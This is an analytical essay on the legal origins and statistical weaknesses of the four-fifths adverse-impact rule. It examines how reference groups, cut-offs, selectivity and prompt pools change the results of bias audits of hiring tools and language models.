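The agencies explained the threshold further in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*. In one example, an employer hires 60 per cent of white applicants, 51 per cent of Black applicants, 48 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 45 per cent of American Indian applicants. The ratios relative to the white hiring rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians. The agencies say the rule does not tolerate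 up to 20 per cent discrimination. The ratio supports an initial inference, and other evidence can prove discrimination whatever the ratio is.

The agencies also explain that they didn't rely mainly on significance tests because even a large real difference will often fail such a test when there are few hires, and because they wanted something that employers could easily calculate. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the four-fifths figure to California guidance from 1972. They found no official justification for it, only a recollection that the drafters compromised between people who wanted 70 per cent and people who wanted 90. Federal agencies later used it to sort a very large caseload. In 1978 the EEOC's chair put the number of investigations at up to 80,000 a year.

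Under section 4C, the agencies look first at the final result of the whole selection process, and if it shows no adverse impact they usually do not challenge the separate steps. This is an enforcement policy, and in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence for a step that screens people out unfairly. An employer could therefore still be liable for a biased screening model even if recruiters later offset its effects.

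The Guidelines were still in the federal code in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. But Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them.

### How courts treat the ratio

Courts have never adopted 0.8 as the test for a prima facie case. In *Watson*, Justice O'Connor noted technical criticism of the rule and called it no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts". In *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia found that the rule had "not been particularly persuasive" as a prerequisite for a claim. That opinion is unpublished and so carries less weight than most, but Raghavan and Kim cite published decisions from other circuits to the same effect.

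An adverse-impact ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a plaintiff to succeed. Some plaintiffs with ratios below this threshold have made out a prima facie case, while others have failed to, particularly when the samples were small. Employers with ratios above it have also had to justify their practices.

*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) is the most useful of these cases for an auditor of generated text. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs, and over eight years about 1.3 per cent of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, against about 0.3 per cent of white ones. Nearly everyone passed, so the ratio of pass rates was about 0.99. The appeals court still held that the officers had established a prima facie case, because the difference was statistically significant. It also warned against treating the four-fifths rule as "generally decisive".

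Raghavan and Kim report that the EEOC's 2023 guidance on AI selection tools, *Title VII and AI*, again described the ratio as a rule of thumb that is not always appropriate and cannot replace a test of statistical significance.

### From rule of thumb to software metric

In 2015 Michael Feldman and fellow computer scientists published a formal definition of disparate impact. A data set has disparate impact, on their definition, if

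probability of "yes" for the minority group ÷ probability of "yes" for the majority group ≤ 0.8

The four-fifths rule is easy to program, and computer scientists came to call it "the disparate impact metric". *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) finds several differences between this metric and the Guidelines. The agencies generally regarded a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but the metric uses the threshold to define disparate impact. It also applies to any decision with a good and a bad outcome, not just hiring. It compares two racial groups instead of several, and it measures against the majority instead of the group with the highest rate, although the majority does not always have the highest rate. Finally, it counts a ratio of exactly 0.8 as disparate impact, whereas the agencies did not find adverse impact for the Hispanic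 applicants in their example, whose ratio was exactly 0.8.

Developers then built the metric into free software for testing models. Watkins and colleagues counted more than 600,000 downloads of such toolkits by February 2022. The documentation for one of them, Audit-AI, called the threshold "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another, Aequitas, applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including the false positive rate, and reported that a model within the range had passed its audit. A commercial tool for mortgages also used the threshold, although the main fair lending regulations do not mention it. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who used it and took the 80 per cent threshold from a rival toolkit.

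The four-fifths threshold could still be useful as a crude warning, whatever its legal status, but Raghavan and Kim mainly object to using it as a target. A court looks back at what happened to real applicants, whereas a developer can adjust a model until it passes. The model can pass without getting any better at judging applicants. One that selects at random will pass on average, and a firm can add well-qualified minority candidates to its test data to raise their measured selection rate.

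Raghavan and Kim would keep comparisons of selection rates in audits, partly because the comparisons do not depend on past judgments of who was a good employee, which may be biased. But they would also check how accurately the model predicts performance, whether it is equally accurate for each group, and whether the same score means the same thing for each group. All three checks require a known outcome, such as whether an employee stayed for two years. They are feasible for a hiring score but not for a short story, which has no such outcome to predict. Raghavan and Kim also consider comparisons of selection rates poorly suited to generated text.

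The misunderstanding persists despite the criticism. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) calls the four-fifths rule the dominant legal test for adverse impact. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) proposes that employers use the rule to flag language models before deployment.

### Selectivity

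Even as a rough warning, the ratio depends heavily on the overall selection rate. Raghavan and Kim compare two employers. One hires 2 per cent of white applicants and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths threshold. The other hires 90 and 73 per cent, a ratio of 0.81, which passes. Out of every 1,000 Black applicants, the first employer hires 5 fewer than it would at its white hiring rate, and the second hires 170 fewer.

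If the first employer offers rare and valuable jobs, losing a quarter of them may matter a great deal to the group, so the ratio is not simply wrong here. But the rule gives the same result when the loss is trivial, and most people would want to look at the second employer first.

Selectivity is a particular problem in audits of language models because the auditor often controls it. A prompt that tells the model to be strict will lower every group's selection rate. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a gap of 3.2 percentage points gave a ratio of about 0.67, but the same gap would give 0.96 if the higher rate were 90 per cent. An auditor who compares two models by their ratios may therefore be comparing how lenient they are.

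### Framing and rare harms

The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000 requests from men and 3 in 1,000 from women. Harmful replies are three times as common for women. But if the auditor counts harm-free replies instead, the rates are 99.9 and 99.7 per cent, and the chatbot passes because their ratio, 0.998, is well above the four-fifths threshold.

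In a 1979 EEOC example, a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record disqualifies 10 per cent of Hispanic people and 4 per cent of non-Hispanic whites. The selection rates are therefore 90 and 96 per cent, and their ratio of 0.94 is well above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies would sensibly disregard the threshold and find adverse impact, because the rule disqualifies Hispanic people two and a half times as often and the figures come from a large national sample.

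A little algebra shows how badly the threshold works for rare events. Let *a* be the rate of harm in the group that suffers less of it and *b* the rate in the other group. Then:

ratio of harm-free rates = (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

If a chatbot insults men at rate *a* and women at rate *b*, the ratio of the rates at which women and men are not insulted is (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). This falls below 0.8 only if *b* is greater than 0.2 + 0.8*a*. When *a* is 1 in 1,000, *b* has to exceed 20.08 per cent, so the chatbot could insult women 200 times as often as men and still pass.

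In hiring, the favourable outcome is often scarce, so counting selections usually makes sense. Most of a deployed chatbot's replies are acceptable, and the events that worry an auditor, such as slurs, unjustified refusals or dangerous advice, are rare. A toolkit that requires a "favourable outcome" will push the auditor towards counting acceptable replies, which hides these rare failures.

A ratio of harm rates can make a very small difference look large. Rates of 1 and 3 in a million give a ratio of 3, and with so few harmful replies, a handful more or fewer can change the result completely. Audits should therefore report the underlying rates alongside the ratio and sample enough replies to rule out chance.

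### Scores and cut-offs

When a hiring tool returns a score, the ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. Suppose the scores in two equally large groups follow the usual bell curve with the same spread, and one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The ratio falls as the cut-off rises:

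| Cut-off | Higher-scoring group passes | Lower-scoring group passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84.1% | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Median of all scores | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |
| Strict | 6.7% | 4.0% | 0.60 |
| Very strict | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.54 |

The model and the applicants are the same in every row, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a ratio of 0.92 to an employer who will interview only the top few per cent. Raghavan and Kim point out that a firm can also choose a cut-off that equalises selection rates while the ranking above it still favours one group. If recruiters then work down the list from the top, they can learn little from the passing ratio about who gets hired. In another context, the Guidelines recognise that evidence that justifies using a test as pass or fail may not justify ranking people by it.

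Dividing average scores does not solve the problem, because the ratio depends on how the scale is numbered. In one of Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiments, language models rated how well jobs suited candidates on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages were 7.16 for white candidates and 8.45 for Black candidates, a ratio of 0.85. Numbering the same scale from 0 to 9 would lower the ratio to 0.83, even though the candidates' ratings relative to one another would stay the same.

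### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City had to choose a cut-off for Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. For tools that select people, the auditor reports selection rates and ratios. For tools that score people, the city's rules define a substitute:

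scoring rate = number in the group who score above the sample's median ÷ number in the group who receive a score

impact ratio = scoring rate of the group ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

About half the sample usually scores above the median. Using the median as the cut-off gives every auditor the same rule, but few employers interview half of their applicants. In the table above, the tool's impact ratio is 0.82 at the median and 0.60 at the strict cut-off that an employer might really use.

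Language models add a further difficulty because they tend to give many people the same round number. Suppose a model scores 100 men and 100 women. It gives 20 men a 9, 60 an 8 and 20 a 7, and 10 women a 9, 70 an 8 and 20 a 7. The median is 8, so only people with a 9 score above it. The scoring rates are therefore 20 per cent for men and 10 per cent for women, and the impact ratio is 0.5. If the employer interviews everyone with at least an 8, the selection rate is 80 per cent for both groups and the ratio is 1.

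Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and it allows an employer whose audit shows 0.5 to keep using the tool, provided the employer publishes the result and notifies candidates. Raghavan and Kim note that an audit does not protect an employer from a discrimination claim. The law covers only tools that issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that carry great weight in the decision. It probably does not cover a model that writes a paragraph about each applicant for a recruiter to consider.

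Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports do not prove that hundreds of employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can seldom tell whether an employer uses a covered tool.

Enforcement has been weak too. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the period the New York State Comptroller reviewed. In December 2025 the Comptroller reported that the department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors examining the same companies found at least 17 potential cases. Applicants can't easily complain about a tool they may not know exists, so the number of complaints is a poor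 measure of compliance. The law has produced a standard format for reporting ratios, but not enough published reports to show how hiring tools generally perform.

### Bloomberg's ranking audit

In 2024, Bloomberg journalists Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti applied the ratio to rankings by GPT-3.5. They gave the model sets of equally qualified fictitious résumés and asked it to rank them for real job advertisements. The names on the résumés were associated with eight groups: men and women from each of four racial or ethnic backgrounds. The journalists repeated this about a thousand times for each job and counted how often each group came first. If names made no difference, each group would come first 12.5 per cent of the time.

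For a software engineering job, résumés with names distinctive to Black women ranked first 11 per cent of the time, 36 per cent less often than those of the most successful group. The adverse-impact ratio was therefore about 0.64, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

The ratio is very sensitive because only first place counts as a selection. An employer who interviews the top four of eight might see a much smaller gap, or a different one. The groups also share a fixed number of first places, so one group's gain lowers the combined share of the others. The audit was good evidence that names affected GPT-3.5's rankings, but it is now mainly of historical interest because none of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured White names as GPT-3.5 did.

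### Other measures of the gap

Several other measures avoid some of these problems. The simplest is the difference in rates, one group's rate subtracted from the other's. Another is the odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so if *p* is one group's rate and *q* is the reference group's:

odds ratio = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)]

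Applied to the earlier examples, the measures disagree about which gap is worst:

| Favourable rates | Adverse-impact ratio | Ratio of unfavourable rates | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1.5% hired | 0.75 | 1.01 | 0.5 points | 0.75 |
| 90% and 73% hired | 0.81 | 2.7 | 17 points | 0.30 |
| 99.9% and 99.7% harm-free | 0.998 | 3.0 | 0.2 points | 0.33 |

The odds ratio solves the framing problem because counting harms instead of harm-free replies only changes it from 0.33 to its reciprocal, 3. Watkins and Chen note that swapping yes and no in the ordinary ratio produces a different metric. However, readers easily misinterpret odds. Black applicants who got the job at 81 per cent of the white rate had an odds ratio of 0.30, which a reader could take to mean that they were 30 per cent as likely to get it. An odds ratio also doesn't show whether the outcome is common or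 rare.

The difference in harm rates shows how many people a gap affects. Even a small difference of 2 harmful replies per 1,000 amounts to 2,000 additional harmful replies over a million requests from women. For rare harms, an auditor should report each group's harm rate, the difference per thousand replies, and either the harm ratio or the odds ratio, but not the ratio of harm-free replies, which adds nothing useful.

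The adverse-impact ratio is still worth reporting for yes-or-no decisions about applicants because lawyers and regulators will ask for it, but it should appear with the selection rates and the difference between them. With matched résumés, the auditor can also count the decisions that change when only the group signal changes. Barach uses a similar test, which resets the features linked to protected traits and checks whether the score crosses the employer's cut-off. Unlike a ratio, this identifies which applicants are affected.

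The standardised mean difference suits scores that have no fixed cut-off. It is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It was 0.25 in every row of the cut-off table, and renumbering the scale would not change it. However, it can exaggerate the difference between groups when a model gives nearly everyone the same score. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, a gap of 0.1 points gives a value of 0.5, even if no cut-off in use would separate the groups.

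For grades from 1 to 10, such as a grader's marks for résumé summaries, comparing ranks is safer because it doesn't assume that the step from 7 to 8 equals the step from 8 to 9. Kitahara and Yamaguchi use the rank-biserial correlation. Across all possible pairs with one score from each group, it is the share in which one group's score is higher minus the share in which the other group's is higher. The result is 0 when the two shares are equal and 1 or −1 when one group's score is always higher.

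The choice of groups still matters more than the formula. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report a very large correlation of 0.742 for Black candidates, but it compares Black candidates' scores under two styles of job advertisement, one inclusive and one that stressed "cultural fit". Their average fell from 8.45 to 6.25, while white candidates' average fell less, from 7.16 to 6.16. The experiment shows that wording affects the groups differently. An adverse-impact test would check whether Black candidates scored below white ones, and on average they scored higher under both styles.

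For rankings, a simpler approach is to find out how far down the list recruiters usually read and compare the share of each group that ranks within that range. If nobody knows how far they read, results for the top 1, 5 and 10 per cent are more informative than a single ratio.

None of these measures has a legal threshold, and the four-fifths threshold of 0.8 cannot be applied to them. An odds ratio of 0.8 and an adverse-impact ratio of 0.8 can describe very different gaps, and a standardised difference of 0.8 would be large. The auditor has to argue that a gap is large enough to matter, based on its consequences for the people affected.

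## Choosing the reference group

An auditor can learn little from a selection rate without comparing it with another rate. The reference could be the group with the highest selection rate, a fixed group such as White applicants, everyone outside the group in question, the average of all groups, or a version of the application that gives no sign of any group. The same model outputs can pass with one reference and fail with another.

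### One set of results, five reference groups

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 résumés, each once under a White, a Black, a Hispanic and an Asian name and once with no name. The model accepts 50 per cent of the Asian versions, 45 per cent of the White, 42 per cent of the Hispanic, 38 per cent of the Black and 48 per cent of the nameless ones. The ratio for Black names then depends on the reference:

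| Reference | Its rate | Ratio for Black names | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rate group (Asian names) | 50% | 0.76 | Fails |
| Fixed group (White names) | 45% | 0.84 | Passes |
| Everyone else | 45.7% | 0.83 | Passes |
| Average of the four groups | 43.8% | 0.87 | Passes |
| No name | 48% | 0.79 | Fails |

In employment, the official reference group is the one with the highest selection rate. New York's Local Law 144 also uses the highest rate. According to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, employers need to make the comparison only for groups that make up at least about 2 per cent of the labour force or the applicants.

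Dividing by the highest selection rate means that auditors don't have to guess in advance which group a system favours. *A Primer on Adverse Impact Analysis* (Colosimo, 2010) mentions federal settlements in which Hispanic people or women had the highest rate. This matters for language models because most of the newer ones that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black names. If a model accepted 52 per cent of Black names and 40 per cent of White ones, an auditor who always divides by the White rate would report 1.3 and might see no problem. Dividing by the highest rate gives 0.77 for White names, which fails the four-fifths rule.

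Lenders usually compare each group with a fixed reference group. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) compared Black applicants' approval rate with that of non-Hispanic white applicants. Upstart is an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price loans. The report set the threshold for the ratio at 0.90 instead of 0.80, partly because a lender can adjust an automated model and predict the effect more easily than an employer can replace a hiring test. Only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90. Asian and Hispanic applicants had higher approval rates than white applicants, so using the group with the highest rate as the reference would have made the ratio for Black applicants even lower. An April 2026 federal rule ended disparate impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Mortgage FAQs, 2026), so lenders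 now have less legal reason to calculate such ratios.

A fixed reference at least means that the auditor compares against the same group every quarter. White applicants are often the largest group, so their rate is also fairly reliable. An auditor who uses a fixed reference should also look for ratios well above 1.

If an auditor compares one group with everyone else, the result depends on the mix of the other groups, which the auditor chooses in an audit of a language model. In the example, each set of names appears on the same number of résumés. If the auditor had used eight Asian names for each White name and each Hispanic name, the rate for everyone else would have been 48.7 per cent, and the ratio for Black names would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.78.

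Colosimo also describes cases in which federal officials pooled all minority applicants and compared them with white ones. Pooling the Asian, Hispanic and Black names in the example gives a rate of 43.3 per cent and a ratio of 0.96, which hides the low rate for Black names. Colosimo objects to pooling on legal grounds too, because Title VII protects people by race or national origin, and "minority" is not itself a protected class.

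The average is also flawed because it includes the group being examined. Suppose that 80 per cent of applicants belong to a group with a selection rate of 30 per cent, and the rest have a rate of 50 per cent. The ratio of the two rates is 0.60, but the overall average is 34 per cent, so the first group's ratio to the average is 0.88. The larger a disadvantaged group is, the more its low rate pulls down the average. The average still has some use, though.

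 It suits a developer who wants to track how unevenly a model treats dozens of groups and has no reason to single one out.

### How chance picks the highest rate

The auditor can identify the highest-rate group only after seeing the results, and the group that comes top has usually had some luck. Suppose a model treats eight groups identically, with a true acceptance rate of 30 per cent for each, and the auditor tests 100 separate applicants from every group. The standard error, which measures how far an observed rate typically strays from the true one, is:

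standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046

Among eight such rates, the highest is on average about 1.42 standard errors above the true rate, and the lowest is about as far below it. That is 0.065 in each direction, so:

expected lowest-to-highest ratio ≈ (0.30 − 0.065) ÷ (0.30 + 0.065) ≈ 0.64

More than nine in ten such audits would find at least one group with a ratio below 0.8, even though the model treats all groups equally. Fixing the reference group in advance would lower that share to about half, which is still high because the auditor is making seven comparisons at once. For a single comparison between two groups named in advance, it would be about 15 per cent.

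The simplest fix is a larger sample. With 1,000 applicants per group, the expected ratio rises to 0.87, and with 10,000 it rises to 0.96. Matched résumés also help. If every group has the same applications, an unusually strong batch raises all eight rates together, and the rates differ only because some answers change with the name.

Employers seldom have large samples. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been 20 per cent and the white rate 18.75 per cent, making Black applicants the reference group. The agencies do not generally act on a gap that a single hire could reverse, although they may if it persists.

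A very small reference group can also hide a real gap. An undated article by Local Job Network, a recruitment company, gives the example of 100 applicants for 36 jobs. The employer hires 2 of 3 Native American applicants, 26 of 50 white applicants and 2 of 15 Black applicants. Native Americans have the highest hiring rate and make up more than 2 per cent of the pool, so they become the reference group. The Black hiring rate is a fifth of theirs, but the gap is not statistically significant because the reference group has only three people. Chance would produce a gap at least as large about 11 per cent of the time. That probability falls to 0.9 per cent when Black applicants are compared with white applicants. The article recommends comparing every pair of groups, which would reveal the gap but also increase the chance of a false alarm.

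Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem in software that checks models across many groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups and calculated several common summaries of the gaps between groups, including the ratio of the highest to the lowest result and the average distance from the mean. All of them exaggerated the true differences, and did so more when the people were divided into more, smaller groups. A developer could wrongly conclude that a model is less fair across forty languages than across fifteen age bands only because there are more languages.

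Their remedy uses the variance, the average squared distance of the groups' rates from their mean, and subtracts the part that chance would produce:

corrected variance = variance of the observed rates − average squared standard error

In the eight-group example, both terms average 0.0021, so the corrected variance averages zero, as it should. On 1994 census data, the uncorrected method showed clear differences by race and age in how often a model recognised high earners. After a fuller correction, Lum and colleagues could no longer rule out that there were no differences. The corrected variance cannot replace the adverse-impact ratio because it does not identify which group is worse off.

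An auditor who wants to keep the highest-rate method can split the sample, using the first half to identify the group with the highest rate and the second half to calculate all the rates for the comparison. If a group had the highest rate in the first half by luck, its rate will tend to be lower in the second.

### A fixed baseline person

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, carried a fixed reference further than most audits. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about people, on subjects from job offers to visas, in which "yes" was always the better answer for the person. They filled each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, for 9,450 questions in all, and recorded how likely Claude 2.0 was to answer "yes".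 They then compared each trait with a single baseline person, a white man aged 60:

discrimination score = log-odds of "yes" for the group − log-odds of "yes" for the baseline

The score is a difference in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so zero means no difference. A score of 1 would raise a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 73 per cent, but a 90 per cent chance only to 96 per cent.

Tamkin and colleagues chose white and male as the baseline because those groups have historically been privileged. They chose the baseline age for statistical convenience, since it was the midpoint of the ages tested. Because their analysis added the effects of age, race and gender separately, a different baseline age would not have changed the scores for race or gender. Readers can also change the reference race by subtraction. If the scores relative to white people were 0.8 for Black people and 0.3 for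 Asian people, the score for Black people relative to Asian people would be 0.5.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people over the baseline and disfavoured people older than 60. The result is now of historical interest, but it shows the advantage of a scale that measures both favourable and unfavourable treatment. An auditor who compared each group with white men and looked only for ratios below 0.8 would have missed most of what the researchers found.

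### Is a nameless résumé neutral?

A comparison between two named groups cannot show whether a model rewards one or penalises the other. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tried to separate the two by adding a control that replaced the applicant's details with "Name Redacted" and "Email Redacted". He submitted three fictitious résumés in 13 variants, under Black, Hispanic and White names, to the free versions of eight AI platforms and asked for a rating from 1 to 100.

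Whether adding a name raised or lowered the rating varied by platform. The fast version of Claude rated a strong finance résumé 3.2 to 6.2 points higher with each group's names than without a name. The fast version of Gemini rated a weak résumé for a senior fraud-prevention job 8.3 to 23.8 points lower with each group's names than without a name.

The Gemini result also shows that the same rating can count as a large penalty or a small advantage, depending on the reference. The version with a Black man's name scored 18.8 points below the nameless control and 10.5 points below the version with a White woman's name, which did best among the named groups. But it scored 2.6 points above the version with a White man's name.

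Webster interprets the Gemini result as a reaction to the presence of a name, but the control may have caused it. Ordinary applicants do not write "Name Redacted" on a résumé, and the phrase might lead a model to give higher ratings by suggesting a blind hiring process or a test. The experiment cannot show whether the name lowered the ratings or the redaction notice raised them. An auditor could try several controls, such as a blank space, initials or an applicant number. If these produce different ratings, the auditor cannot assume that any of them is neutral.

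A model may also read a nameless applicant as a member of some default group, perhaps a White man. The evidence is indirect. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group from a sample of their résumés. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions in at least 98.5 per cent of answers but the White versions in only 8 per cent, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The models apparently read a White applicant's résumé much like one with no group signal, but this does not prove that they read an unmarked résumé as White. What a model answers when asked about race may also differ from what affects its ratings. Webster's models identified all his names as intended, but he asked about the names directly.

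Even a neutral control would not belong in the legal ratio, because Title VII compares groups of people, and every applicant has a race and a sex. The control is more useful for diagnosis, and it becomes directly relevant if the employer is considering removing names from résumés before the model reads them.

No choice of reference group can make an audit informative if the model does not distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones. The fast version of Grok gave the finance résumé the same average rating under all six combinations of race and sex and when it had no name. Webster then had the models rate the three résumés for jobs they did not match. For a human resources job, Grok gave the human resources résumé and the unrelated fraud résumé the same score of 92. Its ratio would be close to 1 against any reference group because it hardly distinguished between applicants.

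### What a name signals besides race

Auditors choose names to signal race or sex, but names also suggest class, birthplace and age. Webster cites research by the sociologist Michael Gaddis, who found that people associate a name less strongly with a racial group if highly educated mothers in that group often give it to their children. An auditor who picks the most recognisable Black names may therefore pick names that also suggest a poorer background. If the White names suggest a middle-class background, the audit compares applicants who seem to differ in class as well as race.

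Asian and Hispanic names raise a similar problem because they may suggest a recent immigrant. First names also go in and out of fashion, so a name popular in the 1940s suggests an older applicant. Tamkin and colleagues dealt with age by stating it in every question. Titles matter too. Keita and colleagues used "Mrs." for some of the women, which indicates marriage as well as sex, though the title affected only one model's salary estimates.

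Names can signal class as well as race, and how much this matters depends on the legal claim. To show that a model treats people differently because of race, the auditor has to rule out class as the explanation. This matters less for disparate impact, because a model that marks down names associated with poverty may still disadvantage Black applicants as a group. To test for that, the auditor would need names in the same proportions as among real applicants, rather than a handful chosen for being distinctive. A penalty for foreign-sounding names might also support a claim based on national origin, which Title VII covers separately from race.

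Using many names prevents one odd name from determining the result. Webster used three male and three female first names for each ethnic group, whereas Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names per group. Stating race outright removes the ambiguity of names, but few real résumés state it, and doing so can change the result. In the Tamkin study, the advantage for non-white people was much smaller when names conveyed race than when it was stated, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant.

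Outside experiments, analysts often have to infer a person's group from their name. Upstart did not know its applicants' race, so Relman Colfax relied on estimates based on surnames and addresses. An applicant with an estimated 50 per cent chance of being Black and 50 per cent chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group. The firm did not test for disparities affecting American Indian or multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

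An audit also needs to compare the groups on the same applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, with White applicants as the fixed reference. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Black names at first appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale because the Black names in that subset were on weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points.

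### Standards for generated images

Pictures of surgeons have no applicants, so an auditor who wants to call them unbalanced needs an outside standard for the mix of people. The main candidates are workforce statistics, population shares and equal shares. The auditor can divide a group's share of the pictures by its share under the standard:

representation ratio = share of the pictures ÷ share under the standard

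The four-fifths threshold has no special meaning for this ratio.

The standards sometimes agree. The *Washington Post* test of Stable Diffusion XL produced no White recipients of social services, so the representation ratio for White people is zero whether the standard is their 63 per cent share of food stamp recipients (the nearest equivalent here to workforce statistics), their majority share of the US population, or the 20 per cent they would have if five racial groups were represented equally.

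If a later version showed White people in 40 of 100 pictures, they would still be under-represented relative to food stamp recipients, with a ratio of 0.63, but heavily over-represented relative to equal shares, with a ratio of 2. A developer could therefore make the generator look better on one standard while making it worse on the other.

The argument for using workforce statistics is accuracy, since a user who asks for a surgeon may reasonably expect someone typical of the profession. The figures also come from outside the audit, and they are the closest match to the labour-market comparison in *Wards Cove*. But the workforce may reflect past discrimination, and a generator that matches it would then reproduce the effects of that discrimination. The figures differ between countries and over time, and none exist for many prompts, such as "a clever person".

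Population shares avoid building the history of each occupation into the standard, and they also apply to prompts that mention no job. However, the auditor still has to choose a population. Shares for the United States are very different from shares for the world, and many of a generator's users live outside the United States. Population shares can also be plainly inaccurate for a particular role, and they make small groups nearly invisible, because a group with 1 per cent of the population would appear on average once in a hundred pictures.

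Equal shares need no data and give small groups a visible place. They are almost the same as population shares for men and women, but for race they depend on how the auditor draws the categories. The target for each group is 25 per cent if there are four groups and 12.5 per cent if there are eight, so splitting "Asian" into South Asian and East Asian would double the combined target for Asian people relative to that of any other group. Equal shares are also poorly suited to prompts about a particular time and place.

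Workforce statistics seem the best starting point for a prompt that names a real occupation, because they can show whether the image generator exaggerates an existing imbalance. If women are 30 per cent of surgeons but 20 per cent of those pictured, the pictures are further from equality than the profession is, and neither accuracy nor equal representation can justify the gap. If women are 40 per cent of those pictured, the two aims conflict, and the auditor has to say which should take priority.

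## Which prompts stand in for the applicant pool

A court hearing a hiring discrimination claim can usually look at the people who applied for the job or could have. An auditor of a language model often has no such people, and has to write or collect the profiles, prompts and settings to run the model on. This prompt pool replaces the applicant pool, and using a different one can change the audit's result for the same model.

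### How courts define the pool

The leading case on the proper pool is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), which concerned a suburban school district near St. Louis, Missouri, where fewer than 2 per cent of the teachers were Black. The trial court saw nothing suspicious in this, partly because the share of Black pupils was similarly small. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison and held that the district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. Figures for the general population can serve for a job such as truck driving, which many people can do or learn, but they may be of little use for jobs that require special qualifications.

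The parties still disagreed about which areas belonged in the labour market. Over two school years, the district had hired 405 teachers, of whom 15, or 3.7 per cent, were Black. The government included both the city of St. Louis and the surrounding county, and 15.4 per cent of teachers in the combined area were Black. Hiring without regard to race would have produced about 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations, far more than chance would explain. The district wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to keep its teaching staff half Black. In the county alone, 5.7 per cent of teachers were Black, so the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations.

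The Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide the boundary. Justice Stevens dissented, pointing out that a third of the district's new teachers had lived in the city when it hired them.

The Court said records of who had applied would have been "very relevant", but the parties disagreed about whether anyone could work out how many applicants were Black. Justice White (1977), in an opinion printed with *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, joined the decision but had reservations about its relative neglect of such data. However, applicant records would omit people the district had discouraged or never reached, and the district had recruited at predominantly white colleges.

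*Hazelwood* concerned deliberate discrimination, but *Wards Cove* later used the same comparison for disparate impact. In both cases, a judge could check each side's proposed pool against facts, such as where teachers lived and what qualifications they held. An invented pool of prompts can't be checked this way unless the auditor ties it to a particular employer and job.

### Results that hold for one pool only

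Suppose a model slightly prefers White names, and the name changes its decision only for borderline applicants. An auditor submits 1,000 résumés, each under a White and a Black name. The model accepts 475 strong résumés and rejects 475 weak ones under either name, and it accepts the other 50 only under a White name. The acceptance rates are 52.5 per cent for White names and 47.5 per cent for Black names, so the adverse-impact ratio is 0.90. If the auditor had submitted the same 50 borderline résumés with only 25 strong and 25 weak ones, the rates would have been 75 and 25 per cent and the ratio 0.33. With no borderline résumés, the ratio would have been 1.

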